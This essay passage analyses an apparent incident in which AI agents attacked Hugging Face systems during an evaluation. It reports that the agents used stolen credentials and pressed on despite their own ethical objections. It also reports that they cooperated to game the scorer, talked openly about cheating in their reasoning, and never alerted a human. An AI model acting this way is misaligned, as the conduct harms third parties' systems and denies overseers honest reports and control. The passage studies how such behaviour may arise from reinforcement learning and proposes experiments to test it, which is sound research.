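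The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the group for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering. But such doubts rarely changed the agents' behavior much. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried to.

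The agents were much more dependable towards one another. They shared discoveries that didn't improve their own scores, and METR noticed no free-riding. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances so that the others could use the results. One promised to run such an experiment, then tried to postpone it, but seems to have gone ahead after reasoning that "continuity and fairness" required it.

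This is the clearest case so far of the difference between humanlike and benign values. People admire keeping promises and making sacrifices for a group, and here these values affected what the agents did as well as what they wrote. They also made the attack more effective. Members of criminal organisations can be loyal in the same way. However, the loyalty may not have come from human text, because an OpenAI researcher noted that the agents' training had in some cases included collaborating with other agents.

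### Shallow values or overriding rewards

On one reading, the values these models got from pretraining never had much effect on their actions. The models had only learned from human text to recognise that an attack was unethical and to write what a scrupulous person would write. On the other reading, the values had some effect on their actions until later training weakened it. Reinforcement learning on long tasks rewards success, and if the scoring can't detect cheating, it rewards cheating too. An agent trained this way for long enough could learn to treat its scruples as another obstacle to completing the task.

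Both readings predict agents that object and then carry on, so the most striking quotations don't help to choose between them. The agents' attitude to the scorer is more informative. They were very careful about how their actions would look to it but seemed unconcerned that it might also read their reasoning, in which they openly discussed cheating. A person hiding misconduct would be unlikely to write the plan in the same file. OpenAI tries to avoid training on models' written reasoning, and METR suggests that the agents may have learned from reinforcement learning that scorers ignore it. They could also have got the idea from the benchmark's paper. If they learned it from reinforcement learning, their conduct was adapted more to how OpenAI trains models than to anything in human text.

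One of the investigators wrote about the incident on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and a reader of a reposted copy suggested a simpler explanation. The reader proposed that the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful for that. This fits the search for the scorer well, and reward-based training would be an obvious source of such a drive. It doesn't explain why agents gave up their own chances in order to help others, unless they had come to treat the group's success as part of the task.

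The overriding account seems somewhat more likely, because reward-based training also weakened a value, compassion for animals, in *Helpfulness Hurts*. The shallow account has support too, since the agents in July faced the same pressure, incentives and gaps in oversight that made models more deceptive in Xu and colleagues' tests. Both accounts can be true, since a shallow value is easier to override. People who yield to pressure can still have had values beforehand, which weakens the argument some make that a model never held values it can be talked out of.

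Developers could learn more by testing copies of one model saved at successive stages of training. Each copy would get impossible tasks in a sealed environment, with easy ways to cheat or to report that a task can't be done. Cheating must be easy because an early copy might otherwise behave well only because it lacks the skill to cheat. If copies from before reinforcement learning cheated as often as later ones, the model's values probably had little influence on its behavior from the start. If cheating became more common during reinforcement learning, the rewards would be the more likely cause.

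A second experiment would start several copies of a model from the same point and change only the rewards. One group would train on tasks where cheating sometimes earns a reward, and another on tasks where the scoring reliably catches it. If only the first group went on to break rules in new settings, that would be strong evidence that the rewards had overridden earlier values. Researchers could then give that group a few examples of honest conduct. A quick recovery would suggest that the earlier values had survived, as the partisan Llama models' earlier preferences did. Varying the pretraining text as well, as Tice and colleagues did, would show whether documents about well-behaved AIs make a model more resistant to rewards for cheating.

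Nobody has published such tests for the agents in the July attack. METR's investigation did not cover how their behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI withheld some details of the research model's training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to ask whether they can trace misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs, and whether it emerged suddenly. OpenAI has since deactivated the research model and barred its researchers from using it, so the comparison would need renewed access or a different model.
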